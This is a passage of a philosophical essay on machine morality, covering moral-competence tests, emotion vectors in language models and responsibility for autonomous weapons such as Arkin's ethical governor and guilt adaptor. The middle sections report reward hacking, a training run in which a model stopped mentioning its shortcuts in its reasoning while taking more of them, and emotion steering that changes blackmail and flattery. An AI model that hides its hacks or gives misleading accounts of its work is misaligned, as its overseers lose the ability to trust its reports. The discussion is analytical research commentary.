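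Models also don't simply reproduce average opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from most major developers with a nationally representative sample of people, using a survey based on moral foundations theory. The models relied on different foundations from people and from one another, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Greater capability therefore won't by itself make a machine's values more like the public's. This doesn't show that the more capable models have worse morals, since average opinion can be mistaken.

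### Right answers for the right reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it does so because of morally relevant considerations. Kant drew a similar distinction with his shopkeeper, though Haas and colleagues are more interested in predicting what a model will do than in praising it.

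Haas and colleagues' practical argument is that nobody can test a model on every case it will face. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author May works, gives the example of a model that decides who gets an organ transplant. They think proof of competence would probably be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A checkpoint gun that spared farmers because it recognized their spades would do well until it encountered a man with a crutch. It would be more likely to spare him too if it spared the farmers because they posed no threat.

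A model can also imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Keshet had a similar complaint. But the road map's definition of moral competence does not require feeling. Semler thinks a robot without consciousness could respond to the right considerations, and such a robot could meet the definition without caring what happened to anyone.

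*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) compared models' explanations with Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. In Kohlberg's scheme, most adults reason at Stage 4, which emphasizes law and social order, and few reach Stages 5 and 6, which appeal to rights and general principles. Kasat put six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had AI judges classify more than 600 responses. The great majority fell into Stages 5 and 6, regardless of the model's size or how Kasat phrased the request.

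This uniformity suggests that the scores reflect how the models talk. If the scores measured moral reasoning ability, small models should have done worse than large ones. The models' failure to pass through the earlier stages is less of a problem, because an agent might reach moral understanding by a route that children don't take. Kasat's more worrying finding was that some models' choices systematically did not match their justifications. Such a model might argue that a woman's life matters more than a druggist's property and then conclude that her husband should not steal the drug. In that case, the reason the model gave probably did not produce its conclusion.

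*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) recommends testing whether a model's values have a coherent structure before deciding which values it should have. Researchers would then not have to choose which humans to compare the model with. One possible requirement is transitivity, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies to models. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, it should put honesty above obedience. If it puts obedience above honesty instead, it has no settled ranking of the three. But consistency can't be enough to make a model morally competent, because a model could consistently rank obedience above innocent lives.

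### Does conduct follow judgment?

Researchers debated whether psychopathic offenders know what is right but don't care. A gap between judgment and conduct can also appear in language models, for reasons that may have nothing to do with caring. Developers train models on tasks such as programming by rewarding success, and a model sometimes obtains the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may write a program that recognizes the test questions and prints the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The same model may still answer correctly when asked whether faking test results is wrong.

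In October 2026 Google described a training error that made such behavior harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning in one training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

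Suppose the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and that the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent. The number of hacks it didn't mention would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to 801. Anyone who judged the model by how often its reasoning contained words about hacking would have thought it was improving quickly.

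Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any production model, and the result doesn't show that the model wanted to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever behavior avoids a penalty, and a model can leave out a word more easily than it can give up a shortcut that works. Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

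The accident makes reading a model's reasons a less reliable test of moral competence. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already reported that written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the relevant test did not yet exist. If an officer investigating a death at the checkpoint found in the gun's log that it had considered whether the stranger was deaf, that would not prove that the possibility had any influence on the gun's decision.

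Later news was more encouraging. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report in December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is weaker evidence about moral conduct if the testers relied on what the models wrote about their work, because they could then have missed silent hacks, the kind that increased in Google's run. Inspecting the finished work would have caught those too.

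Calling a model that hacks its tests a psychopath would be misleading. It may have learned what to say about cheating from one part of its training and how to get rewards from another, with nothing to make it act on what it says. Guilt helps people act on their moral judgments even when they are unlikely to be caught. Something other than guilt might do this in a model, but good answers to moral questions are not evidence that anything does.

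### Emotions as patterns inside a model

If a model's writing is an unreliable guide to why it acts, researchers can try to study its activations directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They called the result an emotion vector. It is a direction in the space of activations, like those that the moral probes found.

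The vectors responded to what a text meant, even when it did not name an emotion. A message from someone whose dog had died activated the "sad" vector, and one from someone who had forgotten his mother's birthday activated "guilty". In another test, the researchers changed only the dose in a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and the activations changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

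To test whether the vectors also affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers then "steered" the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations while it read about some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo formula, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over another would be chosen about 77 percent of the time after a gain of 212 points, and about 15 percent of the time after a loss of 303.

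The researchers also examined whether steering might have worked by changing how the model understood the options. But the effects went beyond stated preferences. Emotion vectors also influenced how often the model hacked rewards, resorted to blackmail or flattered users. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports similar representations in nine smaller models from five families. Steering worked even on a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. The paper also notes that a model can appear composed while its "desperate" vector is highly active.

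In these experiments, a model's internal representations of desperation and calm helped determine what it did, which rules out the view that its emotional language is only superficial. Wallach and Allen had wondered whether good decisions might depend on emotional input, and this model's decisions do depend on something like it. The influence is not always for the better, since the behaviors it affects include cheating and blackmail.

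### Why this is not yet evidence of feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply any subjective experience. Representing emotions helps a model predict human writing, because a desperate character behaves differently from a calm one. Further training then teaches the model to play an assistant. Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, explains that this pushes the model to act like a character with human-like characteristics. The same method could find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, but few people would conclude from them that the model was hungry or sore.

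Steering doesn't settle the matter either. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a concept can influence what a model writes because the model uses it to predict text. If researchers strengthen a model's representation of winter, the model won't feel cold, though it will presumably write more about snow.

It is also unclear whose emotion a vector represents. When the user confessed to forgetting his mother's birthday, the "guilty" vector became active although the model had forgotten nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and do not by themselves track how the assistant or anyone else feels over time. The model can track this by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation, whereas a soldier who has shot a farmer can go on feeling remorse without rereading anything.

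*Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes that a system's own emotion would have to track that system's history and circumstances in ways that the human emotions in its training text could not fully explain. For example, a pattern that appeared after the model's own mistakes, lasted into unrelated tasks and made the model more careful would be a much better candidate for guilt than a vector that activates when a user apologizes to his mother.

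Even a lasting pattern of this kind would not prove that the model felt anything, because a moral zombie would have it too. So finding one would not change Véliz's mind, but Semler could welcome it as a step toward a robot that acts for moral reasons.

But describing a model's emotions as patterns of numbers doesn't rule out feeling, any more than describing a soldier's brain cells rules out her having reasons. The model's emotions may not be imitations, either. *Functional Emotion Without Character* cites an argument by Boisseau (2024) that something can imitate only if it has behavior of its own to depart from, which a language model may not have.

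## Could a weapon be given guilt, and could it then be held to account?

Some language models contain patterns that influence their behavior roughly as emotions influence people's. If engineers could build a pattern like guilt into a weapon, the weapon might do less harm, and people might be able to hold it to account when it killed wrongly. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that armies must not use a weapon unless somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and that nobody could be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons.

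One reason for this requirement is respect for the enemy. Sparrow thought that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. There is also a practical reason, which is that the laws of war govern people's conduct, and courts can't prosecute a war crime if they can't say who committed it. Sparrow accepted that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objected to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. He thought anti-personnel mines were like this, since nobody decides which passer-by will die.

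### Programmer, commander or machine?

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for attackers, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when a machine does it.

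The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thought that blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

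Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands on a house, because she knew that shells go astray. Sparrow accepted that this approach might suit the weapons of 2007, but he thought it odd to treat a weapon that chooses its own targets as if it were merely inaccurate. If the machine really makes the choice, the officer did not control it, and punishing her for it would be unfair.

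That leaves the machine to hold responsible. Sparrow imagined punishing a robot by docking its wages, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroying it. He assumed that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and he found it hard to imagine any of these doing that to a machine. He also set a high standard for suffering. If we punished a machine and then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine and owed it something. If robots met this standard, losing one would be as bad as losing a soldier, so an army could not use them to spare its soldiers.

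Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expected the same to be true of robots for the foreseeable future. Requiring an officer to approve every attack would avoid the problem, but he thought armies would eventually drop the requirement because battles were getting faster and enemies could attack the radio links to the weapons.

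Sparrow's argument has two weak points. He held that if an agent's actions are its own, nobody else can be responsible for them. But when a gang leader sends a violent man to collect a debt, both are to blame for the beating. Sparrow also moved too quickly from the claim that nobody can punish a machine to the conclusion that it is not responsible. A war criminal who dies the night after his crime escapes punishment but was still responsible. Sparrow could reply that the dead man was at least the kind of being that people can punish. That reply treats the capacity to suffer as part of responsibility, which Wallach and Allen's supporters would dispute.

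Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for learning machines in general. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, so society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause. A responsibility gap differs from the "many hands" problem in business ethics, where so many people contributed to a disaster that no individual is clearly responsible, although together they may deserve plenty of blame. In a responsibility gap, everyone's faults combined would still not amount to responsibility for the death.

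*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the replies to Matthias's argument about the responsibility gap. Fatalists think nobody can close the gap, while deflationists think existing institutions can cope with it. Others have proposed ways to close it, such as holding people vicariously responsible for machines with which they are morally entangled. Giving the machine guilt would be more ambitious, because the machine itself would then answer for its actions.

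### Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin, who believes that robots could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers, has come closest to building such a weapon. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, described two of its parts. One, the ethical governor, checks each attack before it happens. They named it after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits, and it sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. The governor asks four questions:

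1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Would the attack break any prohibition drawn from the laws of war or the rules of engagement?
3. Do the rules of engagement require an attack?
4. Can the robot choose a weapon and a way of using it that keep harm to civilians in proportion to the target's importance?

The robot fires only if the answer to the second question is no and the other answers are yes. If it is too uncertain about the target, it can maneuver for a better look. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports to the human operator which rule the attack would have broken.

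Arkin and colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. In one test, loosely based on a real event, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it has permission to attack. The software proposes an attack, as it does whenever it identifies an enemy. But the governor blocks it because one of the rules forbids attacks near cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counts as one.

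This is the right result, but the drone spares the mourners only because of where they are standing. If they had buried their friend in an open field, the landmark rule would not have protected them. A human pilot might hold back in both places because the mourners are burying someone, although she might also attack in both. The governor is a top-down system of the kind Wallach and Allen described, so it is predictable but only as good as its rules and information. Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would become able to identify targets accurately, and acknowledged that robots could not yet do this in most situations.

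### A number called guilt

The other part, the ethical adaptor, deals with what happens after an attack. It keeps a number that represents guilt, which rises when operators or other friendly personnel criticize the robot, or when the robot surveys the damage and finds that it did more harm than predicted. The number never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

As the number rises, the robot loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the number reaches a maximum set by the designer or commander, the robot loses all its weapons until people have reviewed the mission, though it can still do reconnaissance. An operator can restore the weapons by explicitly taking responsibility and submitting to an outside review.

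Arkin and colleagues adapted their formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. In simplified form it is:

guilt added = *a* × (*harm* − *threshold*)

*Harm* is a weighted sum of deaths on the robot's own side, civilian deaths, civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance allowed, and damage to civilian buildings beyond what it allowed. Operators can add to the sum. The *threshold* is set for each robot before the mission, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission gets more important.

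In one simulation, a drone bombed an enemy unit, expecting no harm to civilians, but killed two and badly damaged a building. The deaths counted 1 point each, the underestimate of civilian deaths counted 50 and the underestimate of damage to buildings counted 25. The simulation multiplied this total of 77 by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance, so the drone's guilt rose by 57.75 and it lost the use of its bombs. It attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than it had predicted. Its guilt reached the maximum of 100, and it lost the use of all its weapons. Arkin and colleagues stressed that the weights were arbitrary placeholders.

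As an example of the formula, with invented figures, suppose the gun at the checkpoint has a grenade launcher, a machine gun and a rifle. It loses the grenade launcher when its guilt passes 30 points, the machine gun when it passes 60 and the rifle when it reaches 100. Killing a farmer adds 5 points, plus 40 because the gun had no allowance for civilian deaths, and wrecking a house adds 20. The army multiplies these points by 1 at a quiet post and by 0.5 at a vital one. The gun first kills a farmer and wrecks his house, then kills other farmers one at a time on later nights of the same mission.

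| Invented example | Guilt at a quiet post | Guilt at a vital post |
|---|---|---|
| First farmer and his house | 65 (rifle left) | 32.5 (machine gun and rifle left) |
| Second farmer | 110 (no weapons left) | 55 (machine gun and rifle left) |
| Third farmer | | 77.5 (rifle left) |
| Fourth farmer | | 100 (no weapons left) |

The gun stops after two deaths at the quiet post but after four at the vital one. Perhaps a soldier would also feel less guilty about a mistake made while defending something important. But Arkin's design counts importance twice. An important target raises the number of civilian deaths the robot may accept when deciding whether to fire, and an important mission then reduces its guilt about any deaths beyond that number.

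### Does the number do the work of guilt?

The kind of guilt that Arkin and colleagues modeled concerns a particular past act and leads people to behave better in future. Their adaptor works in a similar way, and it does make the robot less dangerous after a mistake. They argued that a robot able to stop using its weapons when something unexpected happens is better than one without that ability. This is hard to dispute, but the ability doesn't require guilt, since a fuse also cuts off the current when something unexpected happens.

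LaGrandeur (2015), in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, objected that such software acts only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. Few situations in battle are alike, so LaGrandeur wondered how many atrocities a robot would have to commit before it learned enough to avoid new ones. Human guilt also comes after the act, as LaGrandeur admitted, but people can imagine beforehand how guilty they would feel, and that often stops them. The adaptor cannot do this. In Arkin's design, only the governor can stop the robot before it does harm, and it does so without using the guilt number.

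In worrying about learning, LaGrandeur assumes that the robot learns something from each death, but during a mission the adaptor only takes weapons away. If the checkpoint gun killed a farmer because it mistook his spade for a rifle, it would be just as likely to make the same mistake about his brother, but would shoot him with a smaller weapon. Arkin and colleagues wanted the review after each mission to produce new prohibitions, such as one against firing at people carrying spades, but they had not built that part.

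Arkin and colleagues also explained in a footnote that the adaptor's "guilt" refers to the value of a variable and by no means implies that the robot has an inner sense of guilt. LaGrandeur complained that Arkin had reduced guilt to a variable that is either true or false, whereas human guilt comes in degrees. That complaint does not apply to the version Arkin and colleagues describe, which does have degrees, but degrees don't make the number a feeling. An operator can override it with a command, which nobody can do to a soldier's guilt about shooting someone.

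Arkin and colleagues had no comparable model of compassion, and admitted that some people might consider this a serious lack in a battlefield robot. They replied that compassion is already written into the laws of war to a significant degree, so a robot that strictly obeys those laws shows compassion for civilians and the wounded. It would be more accurate to say that compassionate people helped write the laws. A driver who stops at a school crossing only because the law requires it protects the children without showing them compassion. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to model compassion, sympathy and remorse later, in robots that look after children or old people.

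### Coeckelbergh on psychopathic robots and appearances

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that robots without emotions could only follow rules, and that such "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012) applies the argument to autonomous military robots, which without emotions would lack true moral capacity and so be a great moral threat. Coeckelbergh suggested that it might be enough for robots to learn to appear emotional, because people rely on appearances with each other too. Building robots with real feelings may be impossible, and nobody would know how to verify that the feelings were real.

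Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, had already set out this view of appearances. We have no direct access to other people's minds, so we presume that our colleagues are free agents with thoughts and feelings because they seem that way when we deal with them. Similarly, a court deciding whether a man was responsible for a murder can only reconstruct the scene and try to imagine his state of mind. If a robot one day seemed as free, thoughtful and morally sensitive as a person, we would be justified in holding it "virtually" responsible. If it then did wrong, we could blame it virtually, and the robot would only need to appear unhappy about it.

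These two arguments call for different kinds of robot. If the problem with a robot that only follows rules is that it will kill people an emotional soldier would have spared, then it needs emotions that affect when it fires. Looking sorry afterwards would not make it safer and would affect only how people treat it. The comparison with psychopaths is also misleading, because a gun has none of their motives for harming people.

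Coeckelbergh is right that courts must go by appearances, but they treat appearances as evidence of what a defendant feels. If a defendant weeps in court and a guard later hears him laughing about it, the judge will conclude that the tears were false. If appearances were all that mattered, the guard's report would show only that the man looked sad in one room and cheerful in another. With a robot, we would know from the start that engineers had designed it to look unhappy when people blamed it.

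*Are emotional robots deceptive?* partly answers the charge of deception by arguing that a robot without consciousness cannot intend to deceive anyone. The robot's designers need not do wrong by creating an illusion either, since nobody objects to films in which bears and rabbits talk. But parents choose such films for their children's pleasure. If a gun kills a farmer and then hangs its head in front of his widow, she has not agreed to any illusion, and the army has an interest in her believing it.

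Coeckelbergh thought it was too early to blame robots, because those of 2009 did not appear to be moral agents. He thought people should instead blame the users and designers, who would have to show that they were not responsible. He also doubted that virtual punishment would do much good. It could satisfy a desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but he thought it would probably make society less humane.

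An experiment with a robot called Robovie shows that people may blame a machine for what its operators make it do. Participants played a game in which they had to find seven objects. Everyone found at least that many, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five, and many were visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards 65 percent held Robovie at least somewhat accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. The experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, but 71 percent of participants believed that it was acting by itself. An army that gave its weapons expressive faces could benefit if people blamed the weapons in the same way.

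### Machine guilt

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley describes the Robovie experiment, but he thinks a robot could deserve blame because of how it works inside rather than how it looks.

According to this argument, a robot that has to tell fighters from civilians will sometimes get it wrong, however well engineers train it, and people's behavior is too varied for fixed rules to cover. The robot therefore needs some way to learn from its mistakes. Human beings learn from theirs partly through criticism, which makes them feel guilty and changes how they see similar situations. A useful robot would need an inner state that does the same job, which Cogley calls machine guilt. This state need not involve pain, but it would have to represent that the robot had done something wrong and how serious it was, and cause the robot to change how it evaluates its options.

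Machine guilt would do more than Arkin's adaptor. Suppose an officer tells the checkpoint gun that it was wrong to shoot a farmer carrying a spade. The adaptor would add some points and perhaps withdraw the machine gun. A gun with machine guilt would become less likely to treat a long object as a weapon and, if it had learned well, more careful about a man with a crutch. Cogley granted that such robots were a long way off but saw no reason they should be impossible. Engineers might train a neural network on recordings of real and simulated battles in which people had scored possible actions by how right they were.

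Cogley then argues that such a robot would be morally responsible within its own field. On this view, people deserve blame when it makes sense to blame them, given what blame is for. One purpose is to mark an action as wrong, and a robot can do wrong. Another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong, and a robot with machine guilt could report that it had done wrong and was changing.

But a report of this kind may not be an acknowledgment. When a soldier admits to a farmer's family that she should have waited, she accepts that they have a complaint against her. If blame expresses resentment at a lack of regard for people, as Strawson thought, the family wants her to care that the farmer is dead, as well as to aim better next time. A robot could change its settings in response to criticism, as a thermostat does when someone turns the dial, without treating the criticism as coming from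 someone it had wronged.

A weapon that learned from blame might also just learn to write reports that attracted less of it, without behaving any better. In the training run that Google described in October 2026, penalizing a model's written reasoning made the model mention its shortcuts less often but not take fewer of them. Soldiers also hide their mistakes, but a soldier who feels guilty has some reason to confess. Engineers would have to make sure that the robot responded to the wrong it had done and not just to the disapproval of people who noticed it.

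### Is correction without suffering punishment?

Cogley concedes that punishment, strictly speaking, requires harm. He uses "punishment*" for the similar but harmless act of destroying or disabling a robot to condemn what it had done. Human punishment may deter others, restore trust, express condemnation or educate the offender, and he thinks punishing* robots could do all of these without harm, to the extent that punishing people does. People may need the pain of guilt to improve morally, but if a robot can improve without it, that is better. He considers it sadistic to want a robot to suffer for no further purpose, and thinks people ought to question that wish.

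This is persuasive about education, but less so about the other purposes of punishment. The threat of prison deters people because they fear it. To a gun without fear, another gun's destruction would only be information, which engineers could supply without destroying anything. Cogley himself asks why designers shouldn't make robots revise themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong. If that works just as well, punishing them is unnecessary.

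Thinking that wrongdoers should suffer is not always sadistic either. Many people believe a murderer should lose something because he took something, but they would be uneasy with anyone who enjoyed watching. They may be mistaken, but wanting an offender to lose something is different from wanting to enjoy his pain. If a judge fined a billionaire one dollar for killing a pedestrian, the victim's family could reasonably say he had not been punished, even if he never drove carelessly again. Any penalty would be just as light for a robot that feels nothing.

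It is also unclear which machine to punish. If the army has installed the same software at a thousand checkpoints, the main difference between the gun that shot the farmer and the others is that he happened to walk past it. Destroying it would leave 999 guns ready to do the same thing. Correcting the software would fix them all, but that would be a product recall rather than a punishment.

Psychologists have found that people want to punish machines anyway. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the small amount of research on this. In one experiment, participants gave up some of their own money so that a computer program that had cheated them would get less, although they later recognized that money meant nothing to it. In studies by Lima and colleagues, people wanted to punish AI systems for harm but doubted that this would work as retribution or as a deterrent.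 Most were also unwilling to grant the systems any property or independence that punishment could take away. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain dissatisfied whether courts punish the machine or someone else in its place.

That is a good reason for finding out what victims want, but their wishes don't show that the machine deserves punishment. People sometimes punish things that don't deserve it. Cogley mentions in a footnote that a medieval court once condemned a rooster to death for laying an egg.

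Engineers could escape the objection by building a robot that really suffered. But the army would then be sending beings that can suffer into battle, which is Sparrow's other worry. LaGrandeur raised the possibility that a robot that felt extreme guilt could kill itself. Cogley wants military robots to feel no pain so that people can send them to war without wronging them, and thinks their makers have a duty to check that they feel none. Such a robot would be a limited moral agent but not a moral patient. But the inability to suffer that makes it acceptable to send the robot to war also makes punishing it meaningless.

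### The people who send it

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) starts from the same premise as Sparrow, that nobody can make a machine suffer by punishing it, and concludes that responsibility must remain with the people and organizations that develop and use it. This doesn't follow without a further reason to think that someone is responsible. If a machine cannot be responsible, perhaps nobody is, as when lightning kills a farmer.

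*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander had control because she could have left the weapon switched off, even if nobody could predict whom it would kill. That distinguishes the weapon from lightning, which nobody controls. But she did not control which travelers the gun shot once it was guarding the road, so her share of the blame should depend on what she knew, or could have found out, when she switched it on.

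Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that armies already have rules for this. Soldiers kill on behalf of a political community and under orders, so they have always shared responsibility with their commanders. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green was to blame, but so were his superiors. The army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. He told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and they left him on duty. Schieman thinks the superiors' blame is more or less independent of Green's. If so, commanders can also be to blame for sending out a machine that can't kill discriminately, even though the machine itself can't be blamed.

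This answers Sparrow's claim that responsibility has to lie with a single party. It works best when there were warnings, as there were about Green. Suppose instead that the checkpoint gun has passed every test and guarded roads for two years without a mistake, and then kills a farmer for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would treat this like the collapse of a bridge in a storm far worse than any it was built for. In their view, nobody has to be to blame if the weapon is less dangerous to civilians than an army of humans and as safe as the technology allows. Cogley objects that nobody would excuse a soldier's war crime because her battalion was, on average, unusually well trained. That is true of a soldier who chose to commit the crime, but whether it is true of the gun depends on whether the gun chose in the same sense, which is the point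 in dispute.

Sparrow's own requirement can be met another way, because he asked that someone accept responsibility for each death *or* be capable of being held responsible, and people can accept responsibility in advance. Arkin's governor already permits an attack only while someone has assumed responsibility. An officer who does so can owe the farmer's family an explanation, and her government can owe them compensation, even if neither could have foreseen the farmer's death. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend doesn't. But a guarantor risks only money. Nobody can fairly agree in advance to go to prison for a murder someone else might commit, so accepting responsibility cannot turn a careful officer into a war criminal.

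Some legal scholars want the law to name a person for each AI system who would be liable for any crimes it committed. But as Ungless and colleagues point out, victims may not be able to choose to be satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. The philosopher John Danaher fears that a public eager to punish someone will look for a scapegoat. An army, for example, might name a lieutenant who had no say in buying the gun or setting its penalties. Institutions can answer for more than any one officer can. Air Canada tried to distance itself from what its chatbot had told a customer, but a ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's accuracy as for its website's.

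Even so, a robot might do something that would be murder if a soldier did it, even though nobody involved was a murderer. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers suggests how to think about such a case. When a ten-year-old with a rifle kills a villager, the child may not be to blame, and his commander may not have wanted that villager dead. But the commander is guilty of giving a child a rifle, whether or not the child ever fires it. If an army cannot know how an autonomous weapon will choose among the people who walk toward it, the army may likewise be guilty of deploying it, even before it has killed anyone.

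## Is killing by a weapon without compassion worse than killing by a soldier?

An army that sends out a weapon it cannot predict may be reckless. But if engineers made the checkpoint gun more accurate than any soldier, posting soldiers there would be the reckless choice, because they would kill more farmers. Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually reach this point. Many of his opponents think that being killed by the gun would still be worse in some way, even if it killed fewer people.

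### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin thinks robots could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) sets out his reasons. A robot can take more risks to identify its target correctly, because nobody on its own side dies if the enemy destroys it. It may have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from several sources faster. It has no fear or anger, and it may avoid some common errors of judgment. Arkin's example is the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The airliner was climbing, but the crew expected an attack and believed it was diving toward them.

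His main evidence about soldiers is a survey that a US Army mental health team carried out among troops in Iraq in 2006. More than 1,700 soldiers and marines answered anonymously. About 10 percent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when they did not need to. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and more than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. On some questions the marines gave more worrying answers than the soldiers:

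| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants as troops with low levels.

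These figures are a serious problem for anyone who compares machines with an ideal soldier. If most marines would not commit to reporting a comrade who killed an innocent person, an army can't rely on conscience to expose such killings. A robot has no friends in the unit, and Arkin suggests that robots could watch the soldiers they serve with and report any crimes.

But the survey does not show how often troops killed civilians unlawfully, since the 10 percent covers kicks and broken doors. It also doesn't show that anger caused the mistreatment. Heavy fighting may have made some troops angry and given them more opportunities to mistreat people. Even if anger did cause it, removing anger might not help as much as Arkin hopes. Suppose half the troops were angry and were twice as likely to mistreat people as the calm half. To average 10 percent overall, about 13 percent of the angry troops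 and 7 percent of the calm ones would have mistreated people, so calming everyone down would prevent only a third of the cases.

The survey also covered only the harm troops had done, not the harm they had held back from doing. Its results therefore leave out any soldier who lowered his rifle out of pity, which is the case Arkin's opponents care about most.

### Is "better than soldiers" good enough?

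Sparrow thinks Arkin has chosen the wrong standard. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Soldiers can always refrain from targeting civilians, so we can reasonably expect them to do so every time, even if they seldom manage it. Sparrow concludes that deploying a machine we expect to break the rules is defensible only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters.

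He is right about the soldier's excuse, but the officer who decides which guard to post on the road is in a different position. Any guard she chooses will sometimes make mistakes. The laws of war require her to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons to minimize civilian deaths, and she owes this to each villager. So she can take the number of deaths seriously without believing that nothing else matters. If she chose a guard because it had feelings, even though it would kill more villagers, they could fairly ask her to justify that choice.

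Some defenders of robotic weapons add that the villagers might prefer the machine. Sparrow cites Brian Williams, who argued that civilians in the tribal areas of Pakistan preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that such consent is worth little, because the villagers are in effect choosing between two threats to their lives from an army they may never have provoked. That is a good reason to deny that their preference justifies the operation, but a weaker reason to ignore the preference once the operation is going ahead. A kidnapper should still give water to a hostage who asks for it, even though asking for water is not consenting to the kidnapping.

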